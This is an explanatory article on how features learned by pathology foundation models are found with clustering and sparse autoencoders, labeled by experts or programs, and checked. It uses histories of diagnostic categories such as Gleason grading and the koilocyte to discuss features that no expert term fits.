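# Labeling Model Features That Experts Have No Name For: Lessons from Pathology

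## How a pathology model's features are found and labeled

Pathology is the branch of medicine that studies disease in tissue and cells, mostly through a microscope. Over the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks on digital scans of tissue, and these networks now detect tumors, grade them and predict how patients will fare. The networks internally represent patterns called features, and researchers can measure how strongly each feature is present in an image. Interpretability research tries to describe in words what each feature stands for. Pathologists have been naming what they see for well over a century, so there is often an existing term for a feature, but not always.

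Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a model to predict colorectal cancer survival from tissue images, then sorted small patches of those images into 200 groups by visual similarity. Three pathologists reviewed sample patches from ten of the groups. In one group, they repeatedly saw small clumps of tumor cells lying against fat. Their nineteen-word description covers the size of the clumps, their grade, the fat, and a little desmoplastic stroma, the scar-like tissue that grows around some tumors. Each of these elements has a standard term, but the pathologists gave none for the combination, and the team made up the name "tumor-adipose feature".

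### What a pathologist reads off a slide

To make a slide, a technician hardens the tissue, sets it in wax, cuts a slice a few thousandths of a millimeter thick and mounts it on glass. The slice is nearly transparent, so the technician stains it with two dyes. Hematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns the rest of the cell and the fibers around it pink. This combination, called H&E, is the routine stain, and the pathology models below all work from H&E images.

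Pathologists use low magnification to examine architecture, meaning how cells form glands, cords or sheets, and high magnification to examine the nuclei. *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images* (Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues, 2019) follows this practice, using a separate network for each magnification.

A diagnosis identifies the disease by placing the tissue in a diagnostic category, a named class with criteria that pathologists apply. A grade ranks how much a tumor differs from normal tissue. The best-known example is the Gleason system for prostate cancer. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) summarizes its current form. Pathologists assign each tumor region a pattern from 3 to 5 based on the shape of its glands, without considering how individual cells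 look. The most extensive pattern and the highest pattern on a biopsy then determine the Gleason score and a Grade Group from 1 to 5. For example, a biopsy with mostly pattern 3 and some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4, which is Grade Group 2.

A prognostic sign is any appearance that helps predict how the patient will do, whether or not it is used in the diagnosis or the grade. An accepted example in colorectal cancer is tumor budding, in which single cells or tiny clusters break away at the advancing edge of a tumor. The clumps beside fat are a candidate prognostic sign, studied in patients who already had a diagnosis.

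### From patch to embedding

A scanned slide can contain about ten billion pixels, far too many for a network to process at once, so software first cuts it into small square patches, also called tiles. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) uses patches of 256 by 256 pixels, each covering a square of tissue 0.128 millimeters on a side. A pathology foundation model, a large network trained on many tissue images without diagnostic labels, then turns each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding. *SCALE* uses the foundation model UNI2-h, whose embeddings contain 1,536 numbers. It does not train UNI2-h any further, so the same patch always yields the same embedding.

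*A histomorphological atlas of resected mesothelioma discovered by self-supervised learning* uses Barlow Twins, a method for training a network without labels. The method gives the network two altered copies of the same patch and adjusts it until both copies produce nearly the same embedding, while discouraging the numbers within the embedding from duplicating one another. Because training uses no pathologists' terms at this stage, the network need not divide tissue the way pathologists do.

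The numbers in an embedding are hard to interpret because a single number responds to several unrelated things. Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues (2026) call this polysemanticity in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*. For example, the 400th entry might rise for inflammation and also for a fold in the tissue. Reading the embedding entry by entry therefore doesn't work, and researchers have two main ways around this problem.

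### Clustering and the sparse autoencoder

Clustering treats each embedding as a point in space and finds groups of points that lie close together. In a common version, the program places a chosen number of centers, assigns every patch to its nearest center, and moves each center to the average of its patches (the centroid). It repeats the last two steps until little changes. Each resulting cluster is a feature, and its strength in a patient's slides can be measured as the share of patches that fall into it. The program can also assign patches from new slides to these clusters.

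Researchers choose the number of clusters. Yamamoto and colleagues used 100, while Wulczyn and colleagues used 200. Too few clusters will merge patterns that a pathologist would keep apart. In the colorectal study, Wulczyn and colleagues clustered embeddings from a general image-similarity model, not from the survival model they wanted to explain, so they had to use regression afterwards to connect the clusters to the survival model's scores.

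Hard clustering also puts each patch in exactly one group. A patch with tumor, fat and inflammation in it gets a single number, for whichever group is nearest. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lifts that restriction. Le, Shen and colleagues (2024), at the company PathAI, made an early attempt to bring this kind of analysis from language models to pathology. An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns the embedding into a longer list of feature strengths:

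z = ReLU(E x + b)

Here x is the embedding, and E is a matrix, a grid of learned numbers with one row per feature. Qin and colleagues use 12,288 rows, eight times the length of x. Multiplying x by one row gives a single number, which is large when the embedding contains a lot of what that row responds to. The list b holds one learned offset per feature, which is added to that number. ReLU then replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if a row gives 2.3 and its offset is −0.8, the feature's strength is 1.5. If the row gives 0.5 instead, the sum is −0.3, so the strength is zero. The output z lists the strengths of all the features.

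The decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from the strengths:

x̂ = D z + c

D is a second matrix, with one column per feature, c is another list of offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) explains that multiplying by D adds up the features' columns, each weighted by that feature's strength in the patch.

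Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small, averaged over many patches:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The term before the plus sign is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the embedding and its reconstruction at every position. The term after it is the sparsity term. ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in z, which equals the total strength of all features because ReLU leaves no negative values. λ (lambda) is a fixed number that sets how heavily that strength is penalized. Without a penalty, a network with more features than inputs could copy the embedding without finding any structure in it. The penalty prevents this by keeping a feature active only where it reduces the error by enough to offset the penalty it adds, so most features are zero for most patches.

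Other designs directly limit the number of active features. Kim and colleagues keep only the 30 strongest of 40,960 features for each patch. Zafeiriou and colleagues apply the limit across a whole batch during training, so an average of 48 of 2,048 features are active at each position in the tissue, but complicated positions can use more.

The formula rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, but it has no term for what the features mean. According to the prototype paper, this training does not guarantee features that people can interpret. The reason to expect such features is experience from earlier work.

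### What the numbers can show without a name

At this point, a feature is a column of numbers, one per patch. Researchers can do a lot with it before anyone knows what it represents.

Researchers can split patients by how much of the feature their slides contain and compute a hazard ratio, which is the rate of an event such as death in one group divided by the rate in the other. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, surviving patients in the first group are dying at twice the rate of those in the second, and a ratio of 1 means the rates are the same. Researchers can also measure how well the feature separates two kinds of case, such as tumor and normal tissue, usually with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and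 perfect separation gives 1.

Ablation tests whether a model depends on a feature. The researcher sets the feature to zero, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures how the model's output changes. Removing almost anything may disturb a model a little, so for each set of features they remove, Zafeiriou and colleagues also remove 20 random sets of the same size and similar activity for comparison. Researchers can also zero features to keep a model from using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer without reflecting the disease. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, look for features that reveal which scanning set-up produced an image and zero them for this purpose before training a model to predict relapse.

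None of these measurements requires a label. A team can know that a feature is associated with early death and that its model depends on the feature without knowing what the pictures show.

### The labeling routine

So a person has to look at example patches. The program ranks patches by the strength of the feature and keeps the top few; Qin and colleagues keep ten. For a cluster, it keeps the patches nearest the centroid. Ten top patches from one patient's slide may have only the patient in common, so Wulczyn and colleagues drew theirs from ten different cases. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) work on CT and MRI scans. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, they take the top 20 images and keep the five that least resemble one another.

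The next step is to describe the feature in a phrase. Kim and colleagues gave the top patches to two board-certified pathologists and asked them to find the dominant shared pattern and describe it in "standard histopathological terminology". What a pathologist knows beforehand can influence the description. In Yamamoto and colleagues' study, the only specialist who interpreted the images was also the second author. In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, by contrast, pathologists described 25 clusters without knowing what the model had predicted for them.

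A program can write the phrase instead. Wesp and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. They give it the top images and facts about each scan, such as the body region and the patient's demographics. This is fast, but some of the phrase may come from those facts rather than from anything visible in the images.

The last step is to check the label on new images, since a phrase may fit only the images it came from. In the demanding version of this test, people see only the phrase and pick out unseen patches that match it, and their picks are compared with the feature's actual strength. Other tests are easier. Wesp and colleagues show a second copy of their model the same images with five descriptions, only one of which was written for that feature, and ask it to choose the right one. Guessing would succeed one time in five. Kim and colleagues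 generate artificial patches in which one feature grows stronger while the others stay fixed, and pathologists watch what changes in the tissue. This can separate a pattern from whatever usually surrounds it, if the image generator renders the change faithfully. According to *Histoscope* (2026), which presents an open-source tool for inspecting SAE features, few studies test whether such features align with expert judgment.

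### Where the vocabulary comes in

The routine relies on existing terms throughout, starting with the choice of which features to examine. Wesp and colleagues label only the 250 features that score highest for having a single meaning. They calculate that score from organ labels, so a feature scores well if its top images show the same organs. A feature for a texture that appears in liver, lung and bone would score badly and might never be labeled. The Histoscope tool ranks features by how selectively they respond to one diagnostic class, which favors features that match distinctions the current classes already make.

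Pathologists spend years learning which visual differences matter, and they can mistake a pattern outside that training for background. According to the Digital Pathology Association's white paper *Computational pathology definitions, best practices, and recommendations for regulatory guidance*, some features a machine can use may also be beyond human visual perception. Showing the top ten patches for such a feature to even the best expert would not help.

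The dependence on existing terms is clearest in the writing step. When standard terms do not cover a pattern, a pathologist told to use them has no good option, but can stretch the nearest term or combine several, as in the colorectal case. A vision-language model draws its phrases from existing text. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) goes further and explains a model's predictions with entries from a concept bank, a ready-made list of tissue descriptions. If the pattern is missing from the list, the method can only offer the closest descriptions on it.

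The check also doesn't reliably catch the problem. In a five-way choice, a phrase only has to fit better than four descriptions of other features. "Tumor near fat" could easily do that while missing what the feature responds to within that scene.

Some researchers openly start from pathologists' vocabulary. Zafeiriou and colleagues took outlines that pathologists had drawn around known prostate patterns and trained their SAE so that particular features would line up with them. Six patterns each got a set of features, 69 in total, which left 1,979 features unnamed. Any of those could respond to an ordinary tissue component, a mixture of several patterns or a flaw in the slide, so 1,979 is not a count of things pathology has no word for. For example, glomeruloid glands are a named prostate growth pattern, but they were too rare in the outlines to get their own set, so a feature that responded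 to them would be among the unnamed ones.

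## Sorting the features that no expert term fits

The 1,979 unnamed features in the prostate model vary in kind, and those in other models probably do too. A feature can lack a label for at least six reasons.

1. A term exists, but the labeler or the database doesn't have it. Glomeruloid glands are an example. In the outlines that Zafeiriou and colleagues used, two or more pathologists marked them at no more than 1,362 positions in the tissue, compared with at least 3,956 for each pattern that got its own features.
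2. Only a combination of terms describes it. The "tumor-adipose feature" from the colorectal study is one of these.
3. People can see it once someone shows it to them, but they have no term for it. Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the hypothetical example of a body feature that distinguishes subspecies but that nobody has cataloged.
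4. The model detects it, but trained people can't see it. The nearest candidates come from Lazard and colleagues, who trained classifiers to predict molecular properties of tumors from tissue images. For 26 of 35 properties the AUROC was above 0.6, and the best reached 0.97, although what most of these properties look like in tissue is largely unknown. No pathologists tried the same task, so people might be able to see the patterns after all.
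5. It is an artifact. Le, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*, found features for blur, folded tissue, surgical ink and damage from cutting the slice.
6. It is a mixture of several patterns, or a by-product of the way the SAE splits up embeddings. Zafeiriou and colleagues tied five features to comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue in the middle of a nest of tumor cells. Only one of the five had a stronger association with comedonecrosis than with any other pattern, so no single term fits the other four well.

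Experts lack words only for patterns that people can see but haven't named and patterns that people can't see at all. In the other cases the words already exist, but someone has to look in a better reference, write a longer phrase, recognize a flaw in the slide, or separate a mixture into its parts.

A combination that nobody has noticed before may well be a new finding, but it can be described with existing vocabulary. A pathologist who reads "clumps of tumor cells next to fat" knows what to look for.

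The top patches alone often don't show which reason applies. When Le and colleagues grouped similar features, one group included features for immune cells blackened by carbon, leftover brown stain, and marker ink. All three involve unusual pigment, but only the first reflects anything about the patient.

### What the prostate model's labels cover

Zafeiriou and colleagues trained their SAE without labels on 4,048 slides of prostate biopsies, then trained it further on 812 small cores of prostate tissue. Panels of three pathologists had outlined nine growth patterns on these cores. For each pattern, an added layer used the SAE's features to predict what fraction of the panel had marked a given spot as that pattern. Every feature had a gate for every pattern, a learned number that controlled whether the feature contributed to the prediction, and training penalized open gates. Each pattern's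 final set contained the features whose gates for that pattern ended above 0.5.

Six of the nine patterns had enough marked tissue to use afterwards. Their sets range from five features for comedonecrosis to 24 for cribriform glands, which look like a sieve. Some features belong to several sets, so there are only 69 distinct features in total.

A separate network takes all 2,048 features as input and predicts the Gleason pattern at each position. To see how much it relies on the 69 named features, Zafeiriou and colleagues zeroed those for one Gleason pattern at a time and counted how many predictions of that pattern disappeared. They ran the random comparisons on 100 of the 506 test slides.

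| Gleason pattern | Named features removed | Change in predictions, all 506 slides | Change in predictions, 100 slides | Range for 20 random removals, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

None of the random sets came close to the named ones. This is strong evidence that the network uses the named features for grading.

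About half of the pattern 4 predictions survived, so some of the evidence for pattern 4, a category pathologists already use, must be in unnamed features. Zafeiriou and colleagues point out that pattern 4 is the broadest of the three patterns and includes glomeruloid glands, which have no set. The gates may also have contributed. Training penalized open gates, so a feature that responds to cribriform glands could have stayed unnamed if other features already covered those glands.

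Most of the remaining features probably have even less to do with unknown pathology. The 69 named features account for a median of 42% of the total feature activity in tumor areas, but only 12% in other tissue. The pathologists had outlined only tumor patterns, so no feature could get a label for anything else, including normal glands and the supporting tissue around them, which have long had names. Finding out how many of the 1,979 features are unknown to pathology would require comparing them with everything pathologists can already name.

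### How a fixed list of terms hides new patterns

Comparing thousands of features by hand is slow, so researchers automate the work. SCOPE, the concept-bank method that Lazard and colleagues introduced in September 2026, works on whole classifiers. Its bank holds 989 terms, which the team extracted from the captions of educational pathology videos.

SCOPE relies on a vision-language model that gives images and terms embeddings in the same space. It takes the classifier's embedding of a slide, z, and looks for a few terms whose embeddings add up to something close to it. It does so by choosing term weights u, none of them negative, that make this quantity small:

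‖C u − z‖² + 2λ‖u‖₁

This is almost the same trade-off that an SAE makes between accuracy and sparsity. The difference is that the columns of C are the embeddings of the 989 terms, fixed in advance, whereas an SAE learns its columns. The classifier's score then splits exactly into parts:

score = Σ uₖ(cₖ · w) + ρ + b

Here cₖ is the embedding of term k, w contains the classifier's weights and b is a constant. Each term contributes a separate amount to the sum, and the residual ρ is the part the terms don't explain. A language model turns the contributing terms into a description of one to three sentences.

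If the classifier relies on a pattern that has no term, the pattern can go into ρ, which the description leaves out, or the nearest available terms can absorb it and misdescribe it. SCOPE's description of head and neck tumors caused by the human papillomavirus may be an example of such misdescription. It mentions small dark cells and many lymphocytes, which agrees with earlier work on these tumors, but it also calls the picture "consistent with a basal cell carcinoma–type pattern", and basal cell carcinoma is a skin cancer. The odd details could be errors or a clumsy description of something real, and SCOPE can't distinguish between the two. When a pathologist reviewed SCOPE's mistakes, the most common kind was a term that didn't belong in the organ.

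SCOPE's terms do seem to capture most of what the classifiers use. When Lazard and colleagues removed ρ and ran the classifiers on the terms alone, AUROC fell by only 0.02 on average. But they had chosen the tasks for this test because the relevant morphology was already well known, so a list of standard terms should do well on them.

The same choice of tasks limits MorphoRecoveryBench, the team's benchmark for scoring such descriptions. It contains seven classification tasks from six organs. For each of 11 classes in these tasks, the team wrote a reference description from the literature, and a pathologist checked it. A language model splits each generated description into claims and marks a claim incorrect if it matches nothing in the reference. Precision is the share of claims that match, recall is the share of reference features that the description recovers, and the final score, F1,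 combines the two. SCOPE scores 0.50 on average, against 0.09 for randomly chosen terms.

Suppose a description lists four features of a tumor. Three are in the reference, and the fourth is real but unpublished. The judge marks the fourth claim incorrect, so precision is 75% instead of 100%. Tuning a method to this benchmark would train it to leave out new observations.

Gaps in the list of terms make even known patterns harder to identify. When Lazard and colleagues added the missing terms for each class, the average F1 rose by 5 points, and the F1 for liver cell cancer rose by 22 points.

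The SCOPE paper acknowledges that new hypotheses are hard to evaluate, and it presents its 34 descriptions for the 26 molecular tasks as hypotheses that still need outside validation. Some could turn out to be discoveries, because a known appearance may have an unknown link to a mutation, but these would be new associations between existing terms. SCOPE cannot report a pattern that no existing terms describe, and MorphoRecoveryBench has no way to give credit for one.

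### Searching without a list

Stevens and colleagues distinguish confirmation, where researchers test for something they have specified, from discovery, where they ask what a model has learned without specifying anything in advance. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model that was also trained without labels.

A feature with no name is difficult to validate because there is nothing to compare it with. Stevens and colleagues therefore tested whether SAEs trained on unlabeled photographs could recover objects that already had names. They used a second collection of photographs, in which people had outlined 150 kinds of object, and picked the single feature that best predicted where each kind appeared. An object counted as recovered if the feature's average precision was at least 0.3, on a scale where 1 means the feature ranks every correct patch above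 every wrong one. The better of their two SAE designs recovered 45% of the objects, compared with 3% for clustering with the same number of groups.

They repeated the exercise on fish, training on about 56,000 images and testing on 4,600 others with outlined body parts. The SAE recovered nine of the ten parts, including the head, eye and dorsal fin.

These results show that an SAE can find categories it wasn't given. They are weaker evidence about features that match no known category. In the photograph test, at most 150 of the 16,384 features could be the best match for an object, and the scoring left out the rest. Stevens and colleagues say they have validated an instrument but made no new biological discoveries with it.

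In the fish results, the SAE recovered common body parts more reliably than rare ones. If a tissue pattern has no name because pathologists seldom see it, an SAE may well miss it.

### When the reference is missing an entry

Proteins allow a more direct test, because public databases record what is known about a protein position by position. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on ESM-2, a model that learned from the amino acid sequences of proteins. They compared the SAE features with 433 kinds of annotation from the Swiss-Prot database, and fewer than 20% of the features matched one.

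Some of the apparent mismatches came from missing database labels. One feature responded to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short sequence found in certain enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the feature had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The exception looked like a false alarm until Simon and Zou checked a second database, InterPro, and found a Nudix motif listed for it. Another feature revealed missing labels for peptidase S1, a protein-cutting domain, in the same way.

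Another feature pointed to places where certain bacterial enzymes may bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Swiss-Prot listed these binding sites for one protein, and Simon and Zou used that entry to suggest where they might lie in others, though they note that the suggestions still need validation. Two of the three examples are therefore gaps in a database and the third is an untested prediction about a familiar kind of site, so none is a new kind of biological pattern.

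Many of the other unlabeled features may also be describable in existing words. Simon and Zou had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write descriptions of 1,200 features, then used the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate those features. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72, and it varied little with how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot.

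As a control, they also shuffled ESM-2's weights, which destroys what the model has learned, and trained new SAEs on the result. None of the new features matched a biological annotation, but hundreds still responded to particular amino acids. Evidently, an SAE can produce tidy features that come from the data alone.

Other protein researchers treat unmatched features as leads. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that features which help with prediction but have no known function play a role in unknown mechanisms. That is possible, but some reference databases are small. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a major database of short functional motifs had only about 350 entries as of 2025.

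Pathology can also use measurements as a reference. In methods such as PICASSO, pathologists interpret selected features. *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models* (Vilars, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) instead uses maps of gene activity from the same tissue. Its reference covers 52 cell identities, 31 of them immune cells, because the gene tests used concentrate on immune genes. It has no entry for fibroblasts, the cells that produce connective tissue, because none of the tests measured the right marker genes. A feature for fibroblasts would therefore have no match in the reference, although any pathologist could name the cell.

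### Why another training run finds other features

A feature that passes all these checks and still has no term may have arisen by chance. An SAE starts training from random numbers determined by a value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on language models using the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

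They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one, so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder's numbers and once with the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it was paired with the same feature both times and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

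Training from a different starting point leads to a different set of features, because many sets keep the quantity that training minimizes fairly small. Each run makes small improvements from its starting point until it reaches a local optimum, a set that small changes can no longer improve.

An unmatched feature can still be meaningful. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description identified the right passages well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. But Paulo and Belrose found that features shared by more SAEs were, on average, easier to describe.

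The size of an SAE also affects which features it learns. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with images of shapes in three colors and three forms. An SAE with six features can use one for each color and one for each form, so a blue square activates two features. An SAE with nine can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favors the nine-feature arrangement, even though "blue" and "square" are the more basic units.

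Leask and colleagues found the same thing in SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2. When they trained a second SAE on the decoder of the first, a feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Larger SAEs also had features for information that smaller ones missed entirely. In pathology, an SAE's size could likewise determine whether tumor beside fat appears as one feature or two.

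All of this evidence comes from language models, and the evidence from pathology is more limited. Le and colleagues compared two SAEs trained on different collections of images. Both had a feature for plasma cells, a type of immune cell, and the two features' activity correlated at 0.96. The correlation for the carbon-blackened cells was 0.91. Le and colleagues chose these two examples, which both have well-known names, and don't report what share of all features matched.

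Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated their labeling seven times, including three runs on newly trained SAEs. The accuracy of five of the six pattern maps barely changed, while the AUROC for comedonecrosis ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. But every run used the same pathologists' outlines, and each map adds up a set of features, so individual features could differ without changing the map. Vilars and colleagues trained five SAEs per foundation model and got a stable ranking of the models, but only after merging similar features into groups and averaging over many cell types. Both results give little evidence about whether a single unnamed feature is stable when no outline or gene guides the labeling.

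A team that wants to call a feature that no expert term fits a discovery should train several SAEs with different seeds and sizes and report how often a close match appears. A feature that recurs is less likely to be a by-product of one training run, but it may still represent an image artifact, since both of Le and colleagues' SAEs had features for blur. A missing match doesn't refute the discovery, because another SAE may spread the same pattern over several features.

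Publishing example patches and a description of the pattern also helps, because others can then look for it in tissue without the SAE. If pathologists can find it in new slides, it matters little which seed produced the feature. This check isn't possible for patterns people can't see, so it matters more whether independently trained models detect the same thing.

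## How pathology creates a diagnostic category

A pattern that pathologists have no name for usually becomes a diagnostic category in five steps. Pathologists notice it, describe it, link it to an outcome or a cause, write criteria that others can apply, and get a committee to adopt it. According to *An update on the pathological classification of breast cancer*, recognition of a new tumor type usually starts with case reports or small series on how the lesions look and behave. The later steps can come in a different order, and decades can pass between them.

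### Gleason patterns

In 1925, Broders published a four-level system for grading prostate cancer by the ratio of undifferentiated cells, which no longer resemble normal tissue, to differentiated ones. According to *Grading Evolution and Contemporary Prognostic Biomarkers of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer*, this was the first report to link how the disease looks under a microscope to how dangerous it is.

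Donald Gleason, chief of pathology at the veterans' hospital in Minneapolis, graded tumors by the shape of their glands. He also had a trial cohort, which people describing a new pattern seldom have. *Grading of prostatic adenocarcinoma* recounts that a research group of veterans' hospitals enrolled 270 men with prostate cancer between 1959 and 1964, so Gleason could compare what he saw on the slides with which patients died.

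According to *Current grading of prostate cancer*, growth patterns predicted outcome better than counts of dividing cells or the appearance of individual cells. Gleason merged patterns with a similar prognosis, leaving five. Because he grouped shapes by outcome as well as resemblance, a single Gleason pattern can contain several kinds of gland.

Most tumors showed two patterns. Gleason added the grades of the two most common patterns in each tumor, giving a score from 2 to 10, because two grades together predicted outcome more accurately than one. Deaths from prostate cancer rose steadily with the score. Gleason also drew the five patterns in a simple diagram, so pathologists elsewhere could apply the system without studying his slides.

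When Gleason introduced his grading system in 1966, he knew how the glands looked and how the patients had fared, but not why some tumors formed neat glands and others formed none. Doctors did not yet have the PSA blood test to help find prostate cancer early. Pathologists were not yet using immunohistochemistry, which stains tissue with antibodies to show where a particular protein is.

Both techniques later changed what pathologists diagnosed, and the grading system changed too. *Clinical proteomics for prostate cancer* reports that pathologists stopped using patterns 1 and 2 after immunohistochemistry arrived. Gleason had put cribriform glands in pattern 3, and *Pseudolumen Size and Perimeter in Prostate Cancer* notes that they were still there in 2000. *Prostatic cancers* reports that a 2014 consensus conference led to a rule placing all cribriform and glomeruloid glands in pattern 4.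 The same conference endorsed the five Grade Groups. *Prostate Cancer in 2021* explains that these groups separate a score of 3 + 4 from the riskier 4 + 3.

If pathologists had waited for a biological explanation of the patterns, they would have lacked one of the most powerful predictors of outcome in prostate cancer for decades. The early system put cribriform tumors in the wrong group by today's standard, but pathologists could move them and keep the rest of the system.

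### The koilocyte

In the 1950s, Koss and Durfee described unusual cells in cervical smears, which are samples of loose cells from the cervix. The cells were large, with dark, irregular nuclei surrounded by a clear zone. According to *Oral HPV-associated dysplasia*, Koss and Durfee coined the term "koilocytotic atypia" from the Greek *koilos*, meaning hollow. Pathologists now call these cells koilocytes.

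The name "koilocyte" describes a cell's appearance, not what causes it. When the name was coined, hardly anyone would have guessed the cause. According to the review *HPV*, the accepted view until the mid to late 1970s was that human papillomavirus (HPV) caused only warts. In 1976, Meisels and Fortin identified the koilocyte as a sign of HPV infection and showed that mild dysplasia of the cervix, an early abnormal growth, looked like a papillomavirus infection under the microscope.

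Virologists were approaching the same conclusion by studying viral DNA. Lutz Gissmann, in Harald zur Hausen's laboratory, cloned the DNA of a new HPV type from genital warts and used it as a probe to find a related type. The laboratory then used the second type to search cervical cancers for similar viruses. In 1983, it reported another new type, HPV16, whose DNA was present in 60% of cervical cancer biopsies, according to *Viruses and Skin Cancer*. It reported HPV18 a year later, and zur Hausen received a Nobel Prize in 2008.

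If pathologists had waited to learn the cause before naming the cell, it would have gone without a name for about twenty years. The wait might not have delayed the discovery of HPV16, since the virologists were working from viral DNA. But Meisels and Fortin could link the virus to a cell that people reading smears already knew, so the finding was immediately useful in the clinic.

Knowing the cause also exposed mistakes that nobody could have detected from appearance alone. Some cells look like koilocytes but contain no HPV, and *Koilocytes indicate a role for human papilloma virus in breast cancer* describes overdiagnosis of these "pseudo-koilocytes" as a problem in cervical samples. Misawa, Mizuno and colleagues (2026) report in *Koilocytosis in LSIL Cytology Has Limited Predictive Value for CIN2+* that even true koilocytes do little to predict which HPV-positive women have more advanced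 precancerous changes.

### Gastrointestinal stromal tumor

Pathologists first gave gastrointestinal stromal tumors (GISTs) the wrong names. In 1941, Golden and Stout described a set of tumors in the bowel wall. According to *Gastrointestinal Stromal Tumors*, pathologists mistook them for tumors of smooth muscle, the muscle that moves food through the gut, and called them names such as leiomyoma and leiomyosarcoma.

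Electron microscopy and immunohistochemistry later cast doubt on this, because some of the tumors did not clearly show features of muscle or any other tissue. In 1983, Mazur and Clark introduced the term "stromal tumor" for a group of these in the stomach, according to *Incidence and clinicopathologic features of gastrointestinal stromal tumors*. *Collision tumour involving a rectal gastrointestinal stromal tumour* describes the term as neutral between smooth muscle tumors and schwannomas, which arise from nerve sheaths.

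The neutral name did not settle which cells the tumors came from or which tumors would spread. *Gastrointestinal Stromal Tumours* (De Saint Aubain Somerhausen and Fletcher, 1998) described more than 30 years of controversy over both questions. They mattered to patients because the tumors were extremely hard to control once they had spread within the abdomen.

In 1998, Kindblom's and Hirota's groups independently found that the tumors stained strongly for KIT, a receptor protein on the cell surface. In the normal gut, the cells that make KIT are the interstitial cells of Cajal, which set the rhythm of the gut's contractions. This suggested that the tumors came from those cells or from stem cells that develop into them. Hirota's group also found mutations that keep the receptor switched on even without the molecule that normally activates it.

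KIT therefore gave pathologists a stain for diagnosis, a probable cell of origin and a cause, and it gave doctors a drug target. *Gastrointestinal Stromal Tumor*, by Rajput and colleagues, cites two papers that soon followed. In 2001, Joensuu and colleagues described how a drug that blocks KIT affected one patient with metastatic disease, and in 2002 Fletcher and colleagues published a consensus approach to diagnosis.

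Setting the 1983 group apart probably made the later KIT results easier to interpret, even though this category offers the best case of the four for waiting. The group was poorly defined, and fifteen years of argument didn't settle what it was. But De Saint Aubain Somerhausen and Fletcher note that KIT turned up mainly in the tumors without muscle features, the kind that Mazur and Clark had separated from true smooth muscle tumors. The neutral name also did little harm, because it committed nobody to a theory of where the tumors came from.

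### The sessile serrated lesion

A colon polyp is a growth on the lining of the large bowel. According to *Hyperplastic polyp or sessile serrated lesion?*, pathologists used to sort most polyps into adenomas, which could turn into cancer, and hyperplastic polyps, which were thought to be harmless. The crypts (tube-shaped glands in the lining) of a hyperplastic polyp have a serrated, or saw-toothed, outline.

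In 1990, Longacre and Fenoglio-Preiser described serrated polyps with clear dysplasia, according to *Sessile serrated lesion presenting as large pedunculated polyp in the rectum*. Dysplasia was already a familiar warning sign, so serrated polyps without it were easier to dismiss.

In 1996, Torlakovic and Snover described six patients who had many serrated polyps and either colon cancer or numerous patches of adenoma, according to *Serrated Lesions of the Colon-Rectum*. The polyps looked rather like hyperplastic ones. In 2003, Torlakovic and colleagues proposed that some supposedly hyperplastic polyps were a separate group with their own architecture and genetics, and called them sessile (stalkless) serrated adenomas. These made up 18% of the serrated polyps in the 2003 report, according to *An assessment of the diagnostic criteria for sessile serrated adenoma/polyps*.

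When Torlakovic and colleagues coined the name, they knew that the polyps looked different and had turned up in patients with cancer. They thought the polyps were probably neoplastic, meaning true tumor growths. Researchers later worked out a route from such polyps to cancer that involves mutations in the gene *BRAF*. *Histologic Reappraisal and Evaluation of MLH1 Protein Expression in Sessile Serrated Lesions* reports that 15% to 40% of sporadic bowel cancers arise through this serrated pathway.

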